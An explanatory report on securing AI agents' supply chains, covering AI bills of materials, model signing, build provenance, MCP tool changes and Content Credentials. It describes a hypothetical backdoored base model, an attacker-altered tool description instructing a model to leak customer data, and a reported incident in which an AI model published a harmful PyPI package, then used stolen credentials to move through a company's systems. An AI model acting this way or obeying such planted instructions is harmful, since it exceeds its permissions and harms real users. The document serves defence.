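In May 2026 the cybersecurity agencies of the G7 countries, together with the European Commission, published their own list of what an SBOM for AI should contain. It followed BSI's *A shared G7 Vision on Software Bill of Materials for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a concept paper on the website of Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI). The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group sorts 50 elements into seven clusters:

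| Cluster | Elements | What they cover |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata | 10 | The list itself: its author, signature, version, date, format, the tool that made it, and how components depend on one another |
| System-level properties | 9 | The whole system: its name, producer, components, data flows, use of data and intended application |
| Models | 13 | Each model's identifier, version, producer, hash, origin, limits, training and licence |
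| Dataset properties | 10 | Each dataset's content, source, hash, sensitivity, statistics and licence |
| Infrastructure | 2 | The software needed to run the system, and a link to a list of hardware |
| Security properties | 4 | Protective measures, certifications, security contacts and known vulnerabilities |
| Key performance indicators | 2 | Security test results and operating figures such as uptime |

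The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group states that the minimum elements are not mandatory and create no requirements or legislation, though it notes that some countries' laws may already require some of the same information. In *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026), the law firm Morgan Lewis expects that following the elements could help companies meet some duties under the EU AI Act. The French agency ANSSI, in its official notice *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* (2026), expects the document listing the elements to change as AI develops. A large customer could still make the elements binding on a supplier by writing them into a contract.

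For agents, the most useful element is probably the system data flow. Its examples include the interfaces of outside services, communication between agents and web connections, so example.com could use it to record that the sub-agent reads web pages and calls the advertising platform. No element specifically covers an agent's standing instructions. The group considered an element for how much a system decides by itself, because that affects how much damage a compromise could do. It left the element out, partly because countries may address autonomy in other ways. SPDX's AI profile has an optional field for autonomy, `autonomyType`.

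Several elements are also easy to satisfy without stating the facts, because they accept a link to documentation instead. A link to a model card would satisfy the training element, even if the publisher later edits or deletes the card.

### Duties under the EU Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers of "products with digital elements", which include most software sold in the EU, to include an SBOM in their technical documentation. The Act entered into force on 10 December 2024, and the SBOM requirement, as adopted, applies from 11 December 2027. A separate duty to report vulnerabilities that attackers are already exploiting applies from 11 September 2026.

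The SBOM must be machine-readable and cover at least the top-level dependencies, which are the components the product uses directly. According to BSI (2024), manufacturers must keep the SBOM up to date, use it to manage vulnerabilities, and give it to the market surveillance authority on request, but they needn't publish it. A customer who wants to see the SBOM has to ask for it in the contract.

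The duty applies to products on the market. A vendor that sells example.com an ad-buying agent as installable software needs an SBOM for it, but the Act requires nothing if example.com builds the sub-agent for its own staff. The requirement also doesn't mention model weights or training data, so a manufacturer could list only the libraries that run a model and argue that this is enough.

BSI's *Technical Guideline TR-03183*, which is a recommendation, gives manufacturers an early idea of the kind of requirements to expect. Its August 2025 version raised the minimum format versions to CycloneDX 1.6 and SPDX 3.0.1 (BSI, 2025). Both can describe models, so a manufacturer that follows the guideline wouldn't need another format to include them.

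### How complete is real documentation?

Most of the available figures are about model cards, which supply much of the information for a bill of materials. Rajbahadur and colleagues cite earlier studies which found that over 60% of models and 70% of datasets on Hugging Face lack complete documentation, though the items required for "complete" documentation vary between studies. Hugging Face also hosts many experiments that nobody uses, so documentation may be better for the models that companies choose.

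Even ImageNet and CIFAR-10, two image collections that researchers have used for years, don't fully disclose where their data came from. If a dataset's creators didn't record its source, nobody else can fill it in, and the records for every model trained on that dataset have the same gap.

The interviews suggest why the gaps persist. An engineer at a start-up said that other work usually takes priority over documentation, and that he then spent much of his time explaining things in person. A chief operating officer in healthcare doubted that the AI field could show an auditor how an algorithm relates to its training data.

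CycloneDX lets an author declare whether a list of parts is complete, which makes gaps easier to detect. If example.com lists one dataset and marks the list as complete, it is claiming that there were no others, and an auditor can hold it to that claim. Without the declaration, a reader can't tell whether a list is short because the model is simple or because the author was careless.

### Parts that change while the agent runs

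A company usually generates an SBOM when it builds or releases software. That works for a library, which stays the same until someone installs a new version. But an agent's model, instructions, tools and memory can change without a new release or a new workload identity.

| Part of the sub-agent | How it can change | What a list could record |
|---|---|---|
| A hosted model | The provider moves an alias such as `example-llm-latest` to a new version. | The provider and alias, with the hash marked as unknown |
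| Standing instructions | An employee edits the text in a database. | A hash of the text on a given date |
| Tools | An MCP server adds a tool or rewrites a description. | The server's address and a hash of its tool list |
| Memory | The agent stores notes after each task. | The storage system, but not its current contents |
| Other agents | The sub-agent finds a new helper while it works. | Nothing in advance |

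Example.com could generate a new list whenever one of its own parts changes, such as when someone edits the instructions. It can't do this for parts that belong to others unless the owners announce their changes. A provider that hosts a model may also keep the weights and training data secret, and Example.com would then have to enter "unknown" in most of the fields.

Rajbahadur and colleagues report that the SPDX group is working on fields for version 3.1 that would cover an agent's identity and capabilities, the links between datasets and prompts, and each round of fine-tuning.

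OWASP's *AgBOM with CycloneDX* is an attempt at a bill of materials for whole agents, and OWASP marks it as work in progress. So far it consists of little more than one example, a finance agent with tools for searching the web and running Python code. Each tool's entry includes details that matter for security, such as the search tool's read-only access and the Python tool's memory limit.

The example also shows how much is left to do. It records the model, `gpt-4-32k`, as a text property of the agent instead of as a component, so a search for models in the company's lists would miss it. It omits the agent's instructions. Its "service" and "tool" component types don't exist in the CycloneDX version listed in the file, so standard software would reject the file.

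### A bill of materials that updates itself

Radanliev, Maple and colleagues (2026), in *SBOMs into Agentic AIBOMs*, propose recording components during a run. Three cooperating programs do the work. The researchers call them agents, but they follow fixed rules and contain no language model. (Two of them are named MCP and A2A, which have nothing to do with the protocols of those names.)

1. Before a job starts, the first program lists the installed packages. If the list seems less than 95% complete, it looks for more.
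2. During the job, the second program records each library as the job loads it and checks for known vulnerabilities.
3. The third program judges whether each vulnerability matters in this setting, for instance by checking whether the vulnerable code ran. It records one of four results, such as "Not Affected" or "Under Investigation".
4. The system merges its lists from the start, middle and end of the job. It then computes one hash over the merged list, the user's script, the configuration and the output, which ties the result to the software that produced it.

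The researchers compared their system with three existing tools for making computations repeatable. They ran jobs such as anonymising data and fitting a statistical model, then ran them again from the records:

| System | Identical output | Equivalent output | Same software environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run-time bill of materials | 96.4% | 98.6% | 100% |
| ReproZip | 72.1% | 89.3% | 94.7% |
| SciUnit | 68.5% | 91.2% | 71.4% |
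| ProvStore | 22.6% | 57.8% | 18.3% |

The system added little overhead, using about 4% of the processor's capacity and under 300 megabytes of memory. The paper claims this is the lowest of the four, but its own figures for ProvStore are lower. The paper also gives each tool a single combined score, but concedes that this puts the other tools at a disadvantage because the score counts judgements about vulnerabilities, which those tools never make. Switching off the first program raised the rate of missed components by 14%.

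These numbers come from statistical jobs, which should give the same answer every time. An agent that uses a language model often won't, so the numbers are weak evidence of how well the approach would work for Ana's sub-agent. The system would probably detect an unexpected library that the sub-agent loaded halfway through a task. It wouldn't detect an edited instruction or a rewritten tool description, because its programs monitor software packages and those are only text. It also reports problems without stopping the job.

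### Which agents contain the flaw?

Finding a flawed part quickly is the main practical use of a bill of materials. Suppose researchers announce a serious flaw in fastserve, an invented library for running open-weight models, and that it affects every version before 3.2. Example.com has to find out which of its agents are at risk:

1. It searches all its bills of materials for fastserve's identifier and the affected versions.
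2. It follows the dependency links from each match up to the agents that include the library, directly or through another library.
3. It checks whether each agent uses the vulnerable part of the code.
4. It updates the agents at risk and generates new lists for them.

Step 3 can save a lot of work. Radanliev and colleagues cite an estimate that attackers can't exploit about 95% of the vulnerabilities in a product's listed components. The estimate is second-hand and predates most agents, but it helps explain why there is a standard, VEX (Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange), for suppliers to state whether a flaw affects their product. Without such statements, example.com's security team could spend most of its time on flaws that attackers can't exploit.

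The search works only if the lists match what is running. While testing their system, Radanliev and colleagues scanned a project directly and found a vulnerable version of torch, a common machine-learning library. A scan based on the project's SBOM found nothing, because the two methods had looked at different sets of installed packages. A vendor's list could also miss fastserve if fastserve is part of another library and the list covers only top-level dependencies, which is the minimum the Cyber Resilience Act requires.

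Flaws in a base model are harder to track. Suppose researchers find that a short string of characters makes one version of open-base-8b ignore its instructions. Models fine-tuned from it may have the same weakness, and example.com searches for the base model's identifier:

| Agent | Its bill of materials | Result of the search |
|---|---|---|
| Ad-buying sub-agent | Lists open-base-8b, with its version, as the ancestor of the fine-tuned model | Found |
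| Customer-support agent | Lists a compressed copy from another publisher, with no ancestor | Missed |
| Campaign agent | Lists a hosted model by its alias | Unknown until the provider answers |
| Reporting agent | Lists open-base-8b, but someone replaced the model last week | False alarm |

A search by hash wouldn't find the customer-support agent either, because compressing or fine-tuning a model changes its weights and therefore its hash. The ancestor field is often the only link between a derived model and its base, yet neither format requires it. To trace this kind of flaw, a company would do well to refuse any open-weight model whose publisher hasn't recorded its ancestry.

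The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group considers a bill of materials insufficient without tools that connect it to vulnerability databases and security warnings. Those databases identify software by name and version, which works well for fastserve. But a weakness in a model may never receive an entry, and without one, no automatic search will start.

### Why the list can't show a backdoor

All of this assumes somebody has announced a flaw. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Suppose the publisher of open-base-8b trained it to recommend one seller of advertising space whenever a page contains a certain phrase. Example.com's fine-tuning on 12,000 orders might leave that behaviour in place.

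Every entry in the bill of materials could still be accurate. The hash would match, because it identifies the backdoored file. The dataset entry would give the name and size of the training data but not the few hundred examples that taught the model its trigger. The test results would look normal, since none of the 500 test orders contains the phrase. A publisher who had planted the backdoor would have no reason to mention it under known limits. Signatures and build records can be used to check some entries, such as who published the file, but they don't show what the model will do.

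The list is also a poor guide to how an honest model will behave. The developer chooses what to write in the fields for uses and limits, and test results apply only to the conditions of the test. The same weights may behave quite differently with different instructions or tools. To find out whether the sub-agent spends money sensibly, example.com has to test the whole agent on realistic tasks, including some with pages designed to manipulate it.

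## How can someone check that a component is the one it claims to be?

Example.com's bill of materials lists open-base-8b as the base of the ad-buying sub-agent's model. Someone relying on that entry first has to check that the files on the company's server are open-base-8b. They may want to know whether the files have changed since publication, who published them, and how the publisher made them.

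A hash can be used to answer only the first question, and only if it comes from a trustworthy source. An attacker who can replace a model on a download site can probably also replace the hash beside it. Signing the hash prevents this, because the attacker would also need the publisher's private key. To answer the last question, whoever built the component can sign a statement, called a provenance attestation, of what went into it and which process produced it.

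*Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from the AI security industry coalition CoSAI, also proposes signing claims about a model's properties, such as its test score. If a claim turns out to be false, people can stop trusting its signer.

### Signing a whole model

A model usually consists of several files. The OpenSSF Model Signing specification (OMS), from the Open Source Security Foundation, covers them all with one signature. Suppose open-base-8b has four files:

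```
config.json                  sha256:3ab1...
tokenizer.json               sha256:c07e...
weights-1-of-2.safetensors   sha256:91d4...
weights-2-of-2.safetensors   sha256:5f6a...
```

Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe the format. Signing and verification go as follows:

1. The publisher's software computes a hash of each file. It can split very large files and hash the pieces separately.
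2. It puts the file names and hashes into a list like the one above, called a manifest.
3. It signs the manifest.
4. It saves the manifest, the signature and the information needed to check it in one separate file, so the model's own files stay unchanged.
5. Example.com downloads everything. Its software checks the signature and compares the signer with the publisher it expected.
6. It hashes the downloaded files again and compares the results with the manifest. A single altered or missing file makes the check fail.

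Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) demonstrates the last step with one of IBM's Granite models, where verification fails after someone deletes `config.json`. It also explains why signing each file separately would be weaker. An attacker could combine files from different versions, such as new weights with an old tokenizer (which splits text into tokens), and every signature would still be valid.

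Example.com must get the publisher's identity for step 5 from a source it trusts, because anyone can modify open-base-8b and validly sign the result under their own name. Sigstore's *model_signing*, the documentation for the main OMS software, therefore offers no default setting for verification. IBM's *Signature verification* gives `granite.preview@ibm.com` as the expected identity for Granite.

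The publisher can also leave files out of the manifest. One example in the documentation excludes `README.md`, which holds the model card on Hugging Face. Someone could then rewrite the card's list of known limits without invalidating the signature.

CoSAI recommends verifying a model right after download and again just before loading it into memory, since someone could change the files in between. Example.com can't run these checks on the campaign agent's hosted model because it never receives the files.

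### Signing without a long-lived key

A publisher who signs with the same private key for years has to protect it for years. Sigstore, an open-source signing service, avoids this by using a new key for each signature. According to Sigstore, the process has five steps:

1. The publisher's software creates a key pair.
2. The publisher logs in with an existing account, for example at Google or GitHub, and the account provider issues a signed token with their email address. An automated build gets a token that identifies the build process instead.
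3. Sigstore's certificate authority, Fulcio, checks the token and issues a certificate that joins the new public key to that identity. The certificate normally expires after ten minutes.
4. The software signs the manifest and throws the private key away.
5. Sigstore's public log, Rekor, records the signature, the certificate and a hash of what the publisher signed.

The signature remains useful after the certificate expires, because the log's timestamp shows that the publisher signed while the certificate was valid. An attacker has no old key to steal, but one who takes over the publisher's Google account can sign as the publisher.

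The log can't prevent that, but it gives publishers who check it a chance to notice. Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025) advises publishers to watch the log for signatures they didn't make.

OMS doesn't require Sigstore. Example.com could sign its fine-tuned model with a certificate from its own certificate authority, or run a private copy of Sigstore if it didn't want its developers' email addresses in a public log.

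### How the log makes changes visible

Rekor is append-only, which means that its operator can add entries but can't change or remove old ones without leaving evidence. The evidence comes from a hash tree. Suppose the log has four entries, and the third is the signature on open-base-8b:

```
                 root = hash(AB + CD)
                /                    \
       AB = hash(A + B)        CD = hash(C + D)
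        /          \            /          \
  A = hash(1)  B = hash(2)  C = hash(3)  D = hash(4)
```

The log's operator signs the root. To prove that entry 3 is in the log, the operator sends example.com two hashes, D and AB. Example.com's software computes C from the entry, then CD from C and D, and then the root from AB and CD. If the result matches the signed root, entry 3 is in the log. A proof for a log with a million entries needs only about 20 hashes.

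Now suppose someone adds a fifth entry. Its hash is E, and the new root is the hash of the old root and E. Anyone who saved the old root can ask for E and check that the new tree still contains the first four entries unchanged. If the operator had altered entry 2, then B, AB and the root would all be different, and hashing the saved root with E would not give the new root.

This works only if someone has saved the old root. A dishonest operator could also show one tree to example.com and another to everyone else, and each would look consistent until the two sides compared their signed roots. Sigstore's *Security model* says that long-term trust in the log requires monitoring, so Google (2025) overstates the protection when it claims that Sigstore makes such "split-view attacks" impossible and that every user would therefore get the same model. A publisher can also sign two different models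 under the same name and log both, and a user who checks only one entry won't notice the other.

An entry in the Rekor log does not mean that anyone has examined the model. Chainguard's *An Introduction to Rekor* compares the log to a bulletin board where anyone can post and nobody can take a post down.

### How was it built?

A valid signature on the sub-agent's program doesn't show whether the program came from the company's reviewed source code or from a developer's laptop. The industry uses two specifications together to show where a program came from. in-toto defines a common format for attestations, and SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) defines what a build record should contain and how far readers can rely on it.

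An in-toto attestation identifies its subject by hash, gives the type of statement, and then makes the statement. In simplified form, the one for the sub-agent's program could contain:

```
subject:         ad-buyer image, sha256:7d20...
statement type:  SLSA provenance
source:          example.com's ad-buyer repository, commit 8c41...
build process:   release workflow
build platform:  build.example.com
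```

SLSA's *Build* defines four levels in version 1.2 of the specification:

| Level | Requirement | What it rules out | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | None | Nothing | Anything |
| L1 | The build platform generates provenance, which may be unsigned and incomplete. | Mistakes, such as releasing code that isn't in the official repository, if someone checks | Anyone can forge the provenance. |
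| L2 | A hosted build platform generates and signs the provenance. | Undetected changes after the build | Someone can interfere during the build. |
| L3 | The platform also isolates builds from one another and keeps the signing key out of their reach. | Most interference during the build | The source code itself may be harmful, or an attacker may find a serious flaw in the platform. |

The difference between L2 and L3 mattered in May 2026. CybelAngel's *TanStack Npm Supply-Chain Attack* reports that on 11 May attackers published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages from TanStack, a widely used set of web-development libraries, on the JavaScript registry npm. One of the packages had over 12.7 million downloads a week. All the malicious versions had valid SLSA provenance because the project's own release process produced them.

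SLSA's *Mini Shai-Hulud* (2026) attributes this to a lack of isolation between builds. One build was able to influence another through a shared cache, and L2 doesn't require builds to be isolated. SLSA recommends using a builder that prevents this, and it advises users to check that a package came from the builder they expected instead of accepting any valid attestation. Checking the builder is sound advice, but it probably wouldn't have stopped these packages, since the expected builder built them.

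### Training runs that nobody can repeat

An outsider can check the build record for some ordinary software by repeating the build. If the same source code produces a file with the same hash, the record is almost certainly right. This rarely works for large models, because training usually involves random choices and many processors add numbers in an order that varies from run to run. The order slightly changes the rounding, and the differences grow over millions of steps. A second training run on the same data can therefore produce a model that behaves similarly but has a different hash.

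SLSA's levels don't require repeating the build. At L2, the platform can sign the provenance during the original run, and a training platform could do the same. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) applies the same approach to a model's inputs, which include datasets, source code, frameworks and pretrained models. The record for the sub-agent's model would then contain the hashes of open-base-8b, the 12,000 past orders and the training script. OMS can compute a single hash for a whole model, so the record needn't list each file.

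An auditor can't confirm which data a model was trained on by training it again and comparing test results, because similar scores don't prove that the original run used the listed data. The auditor has to trust the platform that signed the record, so protecting that platform matters more for models than for programs that others can rebuild.

It may also be harder to protect. A large training run can last weeks, and engineers may restart it, change settings or remove faulty data during it. The record is complete only if it includes those changes. CoSAI also points out that an insider could tamper with a model between training and publication, so it recommends one attestation at training and another at publication.

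The tools for this are still basic. CoSAI describes three levels of maturity. The first is a signature on the files, the second links a model's signature to those of its base model and other inputs, and the third adds structured records that software can check against a company's rules. OMS mostly supports the first level. In September 2025, CoSAI still listed signed provenance as a goal for future OMS releases. A separate Sigstore project generates SLSA provenance for models, but only for those trained on GitHub's build service or Google's cloud.

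### How many publishers sign?

Among the large model hubs, NVIDIA's NGC Catalog has gone furthest in signing models. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* says the company has signed every model it publishes there since March 2025. Users can see a "Signed" badge on the model's page or verify the signature themselves.

Other examples are more tentative. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (July 2025) describes a prototype at Kaggle, Google's model hub, in which the hub signs each model with the uploader's identity during upload. Publishers don't have to do anything new, but users depend on the hub to assign the right identity. IBM signs its Granite models but calls the feature experimental. The signing software reached version 1.0 in April 2025, but the October release, 1.1.1, was still labeled "alpha". None of these sources gives the share of public models that are signed.

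Package registries have better figures, and they matter for agents too, because agents consist largely of ordinary libraries. Much of the progress has come from trusted publishing, in which a registry accepts uploads from a named build process with a short-lived token, so the publisher needs no long-lived key. GitHub's *Our plan for a more secure npm supply chain* gives the dates when registries introduced it:

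| Registry | Main use | Trusted publishing since |
|---|---|---|
| PyPI | Python | April 2023 |
| RubyGems | Ruby | December 2023 |
| crates.io | Rust | July 2025 |
| npm | JavaScript | July 2025 |
| NuGet | .NET | September 2025 |

PyPI added attestations in November 2024. Each one links a file to the repository, build process and exact version of the code that produced it (PyPI, 2024). PyPI refuses any attestation it can't verify, because many older signatures on the site had turned out to be impossible to check. *PyPI now supports digital attestations* reports that there were over 20,000 attestations at launch, and that 20 of the top 360 packages had them. PyPI (2025) reports that 17% of the year's uploads included an attestation, which would be about 660,000 of its 3.9 million new files. More than 50,000 projects were using trusted publishing.

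On npm, publishers who use trusted publishing get provenance automatically unless they opt out, according to GitHub's *npm trusted publishing with OIDC is generally available* (2025). But in 2026, Commit's *Half of npm's Top Packages Don't Use Trusted Publishing* found that about half of the 27 most-downloaded packages didn't use trusted publishing. The sample is tiny, and Commit, which sells package scores, dates the feature to 2023, two years before GitHub does.

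Automatic signing seems to be the best way to raise these numbers. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024), which also covers Hugging Face, found that a registry's policy influences signing more than news of attacks does. All these figures count what publishers produce, not how many users check a signature before running the code.

### When an approved tool changes

Suppose example.com's security team reviewed and approved the advertising platform's "create campaign" tool in October. The sub-agent fetches the tool's current description from the platform's MCP server rather than keeping the one the team read. In November, someone at the platform, or an attacker who has broken into it, could add an instruction for the model to include customer data with every order. The tool's name and address would stay the same, but nobody at example.com would have approved the new text.

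MCP lets a server announce that its tools have changed, but a dishonest server can skip the announcement, and even a server that sends it doesn't have to wait for approval. Companies can protect themselves in three ways.

**Registries** help show who published a server. MCP's official registry, which opened as a preview in September 2025, ties each server's name to a GitHub account or internet domain and lists where to find the server. A company can also keep its own registry of approved servers. But an entry for a remote server gives its address, and what the server sends from that address can change later.

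**Version pinning** means accepting only one exact version. If example.com runs an MCP server itself, from a package on npm or PyPI, it can pin the package's version and hash, check its attestations, and review each update before installing it. It can't do this with the platform's server, because the platform decides which version to run. But example.com can store a hash of each approved tool definition (its name, description and inputs) and block the tool when the hash changes. Some security products for MCP already do this. Every harmless rewording then needs a new review, and reviewers who see dozens of changes a week may stop reading them closely.

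**Signed tool definitions** would let the sub-agent detect changes by anyone who doesn't have the publisher's key. They are the least developed of the three. The November 2025 version of MCP has no standard signature for a tool definition. The Enhanced Tool Definition Interface, a 2025 research proposal, would add signatures and version numbers and require new approval after a change. CoSAI expects the methods for signing models to work for agents too, once the software exists.

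The two methods that work on the definition itself give different results:

| Later change | Stored hash | Publisher's signature |
|---|---|---|
| A proxy between the companies rewrites the description. | Detected | Detected |
| The platform rewrites the description and signs it again. | Detected | Missed, unless a new version needs approval |
| The platform changes the tool's code but not its description. | Missed | Missed |
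| The tool returns a result with a hidden instruction. | Missed | Missed |

A stored hash is the better choice for now, since example.com can use it without waiting for the platform. For the last two rows, example.com needs other safeguards, such as limits on what the sub-agent may spend and which data it can read.

### A harmful package on 15 systems

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* disclosed that its model Claude Mythos 5 had published a harmful package on PyPI during a hacking exercise in a test environment. The model's instructions said that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. It concluded that the real PyPI registry was part of the simulation, created an account there and uploaded the package. The package was public for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems before PyPI's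 security systems removed it.

Anthropic doesn't mention any attestations for the package, and PyPI doesn't require them. Suppose it had come with both a publisher attestation and a build attestation, all of them valid:

- The hash would have matched, because nobody changed the file after the upload.
- The publisher's identity would have led to an account that the model had just created, with nothing to connect it to Anthropic.
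- The build record would have shown which code and which build process produced the package. Both could have been exactly as recorded.

All of this would have been true, but the package would have been just as harmful. Provenance shows where code came from, but someone still has to judge whether the source deserves trust and check what the code does. The TanStack packages were harmful even though they came from a source that millions of people had good reason to trust.

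A rule against packages without attestations might have kept this one out, but it would also have excluded 83% of PyPI's uploads in 2025, and an attacker could satisfy it by opening an account with a build service. A list of approved publishers would have worked better here because a new account wouldn't have been on it, though such a list wouldn't have helped with TanStack.

Checking the code itself can help in both cases. Since September 2026, npm's maintainers have been able to approve a staged package (one uploaded but not yet released) only after a malware scan finishes, according to GitHub's *Multiple trusted publishing configurations for npm* (2026). But scanning has its own risks. One of the 15 systems belonged to a security company that installs new packages to look for malware. The model obtained credentials from that system and used them to reach more of the company's infrastructure.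 A scanner should therefore run unknown code on an isolated machine that holds no useful credentials.

Example.com could also wait a day before installing any new release. That would have been enough here, and PyPI says it dealt with 92% of malware reports within 24 hours in 2025. The delay would also hold up urgent security fixes, so the company would need a way to let those through after a quick review.

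## What do Content Credentials show about an agent's output?

Signatures and build records help example.com check what goes into its agents. People outside the company see only the agents' output, such as the advertising image Ana asked for. Someone who sees that image on a cycling site may want to know whether it is a photograph or was made by an AI system.

Content Credentials are signed records of a media file's origin and edits, usually stored in the file itself. The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025) traces them to 2021, when six companies, including Microsoft, Adobe and the BBC, agreed to develop them together. The resulting Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) maintains the specification. Image generators and Adobe's editing software now attach the credentials, and in October 2023 Leica became the first company to build them into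 a consumer camera, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026).

The current version of the C2PA specification is 2.4, which *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues, 2026) dates to April 2026. C2PA calls the specification an international standard, but Golaszewski and colleagues object that an industry coalition produced it and that it is not a government or international standard.

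### The parts of a manifest

"Content Credential" is the everyday name for what the specification calls a C2PA manifest. (The signed list of a model's files is also called a manifest, but the two formats are unrelated.) A C2PA manifest has three parts:

- **Assertions** are statements about the file, such as when a program created it and with what tool.
- The **claim** lists the assertions with their hashes.
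- The **claim signature** covers the claim, so nobody can change an assertion without leaving evidence.

C2PA (2025) lists 20 standard kinds of assertion, and every manifest must contain two of them. One records the actions that the signer says were performed on the file. The other is the hard binding, a hash of the file's content that ties the manifest to that specific file. The hash must exclude the manifest's own bytes, and the signer may exclude other parts of the file, such as the location where a camera took a picture.

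A manifest can also refer to earlier material, which C2PA calls ingredients. A parent ingredient is the file that someone edited to make the current one. A component is a part placed inside the current file, such as a clip in a longer video. An input, such as a prompt, helped to produce the file.

### From the image tool to the cropped banner

The campaign agent doesn't draw Ana's image itself. It calls an image-generating tool from another company, here the invented Example Images, and that company's software writes the first manifest. In simplified form:

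```
signed by:              Example Images
actions:
  action:               c2pa.created
  when:                 2026-11-04T13:59:54Z
  softwareAgent:        Example Images 4.0
  digitalSourceType:    trainedAlgorithmicMedia
hard binding:           hash of the original image
```

`digitalSourceType` is the main field for identifying AI output. The value `trainedAlgorithmicMedia` means a trained model made the whole image without using existing media as its main material. Other values cover a photograph that someone improved with AI and a composite with at least one AI-generated element.

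An employee then crops the image to fit a banner. If the editing program supports Content Credentials, it keeps the first manifest and adds a second:

```
signed by:              Example Editor
ingredient:
  relationship:         parentOf
  activeManifest:       the first manifest
actions:
  action 1:             c2pa.opened
  action 2:             c2pa.edited
    when:               2026-11-04T15:20:00Z
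    softwareAgent:      Example Editor 12.1
    digitalSourceType:  humanEdits
hard binding:           hash of the cropped image
```

Both follow the patterns in C2PA's July 2026 white paper, *Use of Content Credentials to identity synthetic and non-synthetic content*. If the agent had cropped the image with another AI tool, the second action would carry one of the AI values instead of `humanEdits`.

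A reader who wants to check the banner can open it in a validator, a program or website that goes through roughly these steps:

1. It finds the manifests in the file and starts with the last one, the active manifest.
2. It checks the claim signature and follows the signer's certificate up to an authority that C2PA recognises.
3. It uses the time-stamp, if there is one, to check that the certificate was valid when the editor signed.
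4. It hashes each assertion and compares the results with the claim.
5. It hashes the image and compares the result with the hard binding.
6. It follows the ingredient back to the first manifest, where it finds `trainedAlgorithmicMedia`.

The validator can't repeat step 5 for the first manifest, because that hash belongs to the uncropped image, which the reader doesn't have. The editing program could check the hash when the employee opened the file, and C2PA has such programs record the result in the new manifest. The reader therefore relies on the editing program's maker for the link between the two images.

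Step 6 is easy to neglect. Software that reads only the last manifest finds `humanEdits` and might treat the banner as a person's work.

### Why the agent doesn't sign

Neither signature comes from the campaign agent, Ana or example.com. The signer is normally the company whose software or hardware produced the manifest, according to *Identity Assertion* (2024) from the Creator Assertions Working Group (CAWG), which writes additions to C2PA's specification. In The Washington Post's test, for example, a video from OpenAI's generator Sora had credentials marked "Issued by OpenAI", regardless of who had asked for it.

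C2PA's trust system encourages this. A validator accepts a signature if its certificate leads back to an authority on the C2PA Trust List, and those authorities issue certificates for hardware and software products. To qualify a product, its maker signs a legal agreement with C2PA and provides evidence of conformance. The certificate records the product's security level, which depends partly on how well the product protects its signing key. This procedure suits a camera model or an image generator that will produce millions of files, but is poorly suited to an agent that exists for 46 seconds. The campaign agent's own workload certificate wouldn't help, because example.com's authority isn't on the list.

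CAWG's identity assertion can add a person or organisation. The holder of a separate credential proves control of a digital identity and uses it to document a named actor's role in the file's history. For example, example.com could identify itself as the banner's publisher. C2PA's *Content Credentials* specification counts both people and software as "actors", so perhaps an agent could have an identity assertion too. But the assertion would document the agent's part in making the image, not Ana's permission to make it.

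### Models, prompts and documents

The newer `c2pa.ai-disclosure` assertion gives more detail about the AI system. It must include the model type and can include the model's name and identifier, the scientific domain of the content and the level of human oversight. C2PA's example of an oversight level, `prompt_guided`, fits equally well whether Ana or the campaign agent wrote the prompt, although the two cases involve very different amounts of human attention.

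A manifest can include the prompt, the random seed, the model's settings and any reference images as input ingredients. C2PA calls these the "generation recipe". An investigator might find the recipe useful if example.com had turned off content capture in its traces, but the campaign agent would have written the prompt, which may differ from what Ana asked for. Everyone who downloads the banner can also read the recipe, and the prompt might mention a product that Ana's company hasn't announced. C2PA warns that prompts may contain personal data and advises software makers to get the prompt author's consent.

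None of these fields records delegated authority. Despite its name, `softwareAgent` identifies the tool that performed an action, and nothing in the white paper links that tool to an agent, the agent to Ana, or Ana to a spending limit. C2PA allows custom fields, so a company whose software writes manifests could add an agent's identifier, but other companies' validators couldn't check it.

Content Credentials work for images, video, audio and PDF files, and version 2.3 added live video and unstructured text files. If a format can't hold a manifest, the publisher can keep the manifest in a separate file. The software can also mark which part of a file an action changed. For example, if the campaign agent wrote the summary of a PDF report and Ana wrote the rest, the manifest could list paragraphs 3 to 5 of the first section as AI-generated. However, many editing tools don't track regions this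 precisely, and C2PA lets them leave this information out.

### Do platforms keep and show the credentials?

A manifest helps the public only if it reaches them. In October 2025 The Washington Post generated one video with Sora, confirmed that it had Content Credentials, and posted it to eight social platforms with their default settings. All eight removed the credentials. Only YouTube displayed any notice, and viewers had to open the video's description to see it. The notice read "Altered or synthetic content" and didn't mention AI.

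One video is a small test, but larger ones also found serious gaps. Indicator, an online publication about digital deception, has run two audits of how five platforms label AI content:

| Audit | Material | Share labelled as AI-generated |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 516 posts with images and videos | 169 posts, or 33%; Pinterest did best with 55% |
| March 2026 | More than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools | LinkedIn and Pinterest 67%, YouTube about 50%, TikTok about a third, Instagram 15 of 105 images |

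Indicator found in its first audit that Google and Meta often failed to label content from their own AI tools. In its second, it found that labeling had improved on every platform except Instagram. Both audits tested whether platforms labeled content, not whether they preserved the credentials. A platform can read a manifest, add a label and then discard the manifest, so viewers can't check it themselves.

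The failures in March came from fairly mundane mismatches between the metadata that generators write and the metadata that platforms read. IPTC, the news industry's standards body, compared the two. OpenAI and Google put the source type in a C2PA manifest, but they use different versions of the specification. Meta records the source type with the same vocabulary, but in ordinary, unsigned photo metadata. LinkedIn read C2PA manifests but not the ordinary metadata, so it recognised everything from OpenAI and Google but nothing from Meta. Pinterest read both kinds but couldn't interpret Google's more complex manifests. Each platform missed one of the three generators, which probably explains why both ended up at 67%.

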